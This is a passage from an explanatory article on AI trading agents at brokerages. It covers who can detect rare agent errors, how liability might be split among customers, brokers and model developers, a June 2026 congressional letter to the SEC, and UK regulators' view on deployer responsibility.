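Customers, however, cannot do the testing, because one account produces far too few orders to reveal a rare error. A broker sees the orders of all its customers' agents and controls whether those agents can trade. It can also sometimes distinguish an error from a bad bet, since Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did.

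It would be sensible to divide liability according to who controls each risk, though most brokers' current terms are far from this. Customers would bear market losses and the results of their own vague instructions. The broker would pay if its gate let through an order that broke a published limit, and whoever changes the model would be liable for failing to re-test it.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents. Boston 25 News reports that they asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They were also concerned that brokers could avoid their duties to investors by describing agents as third-party tools. They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025, and asked for a reply by 31 July. When Finder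 reviewed the brokers' terms that summer, it knew of no public response.

The third-party argument is weaker now that Robinhood has announced agents inside its own app, where it supplies the interface and the choice of models. The UK regulators would probably not accept the argument for such a product, because they say an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". Their statement is less clear about an agent that a customer brings from elsewhere, because the broker, the developer and the customer could each say that one of the others deployed it.
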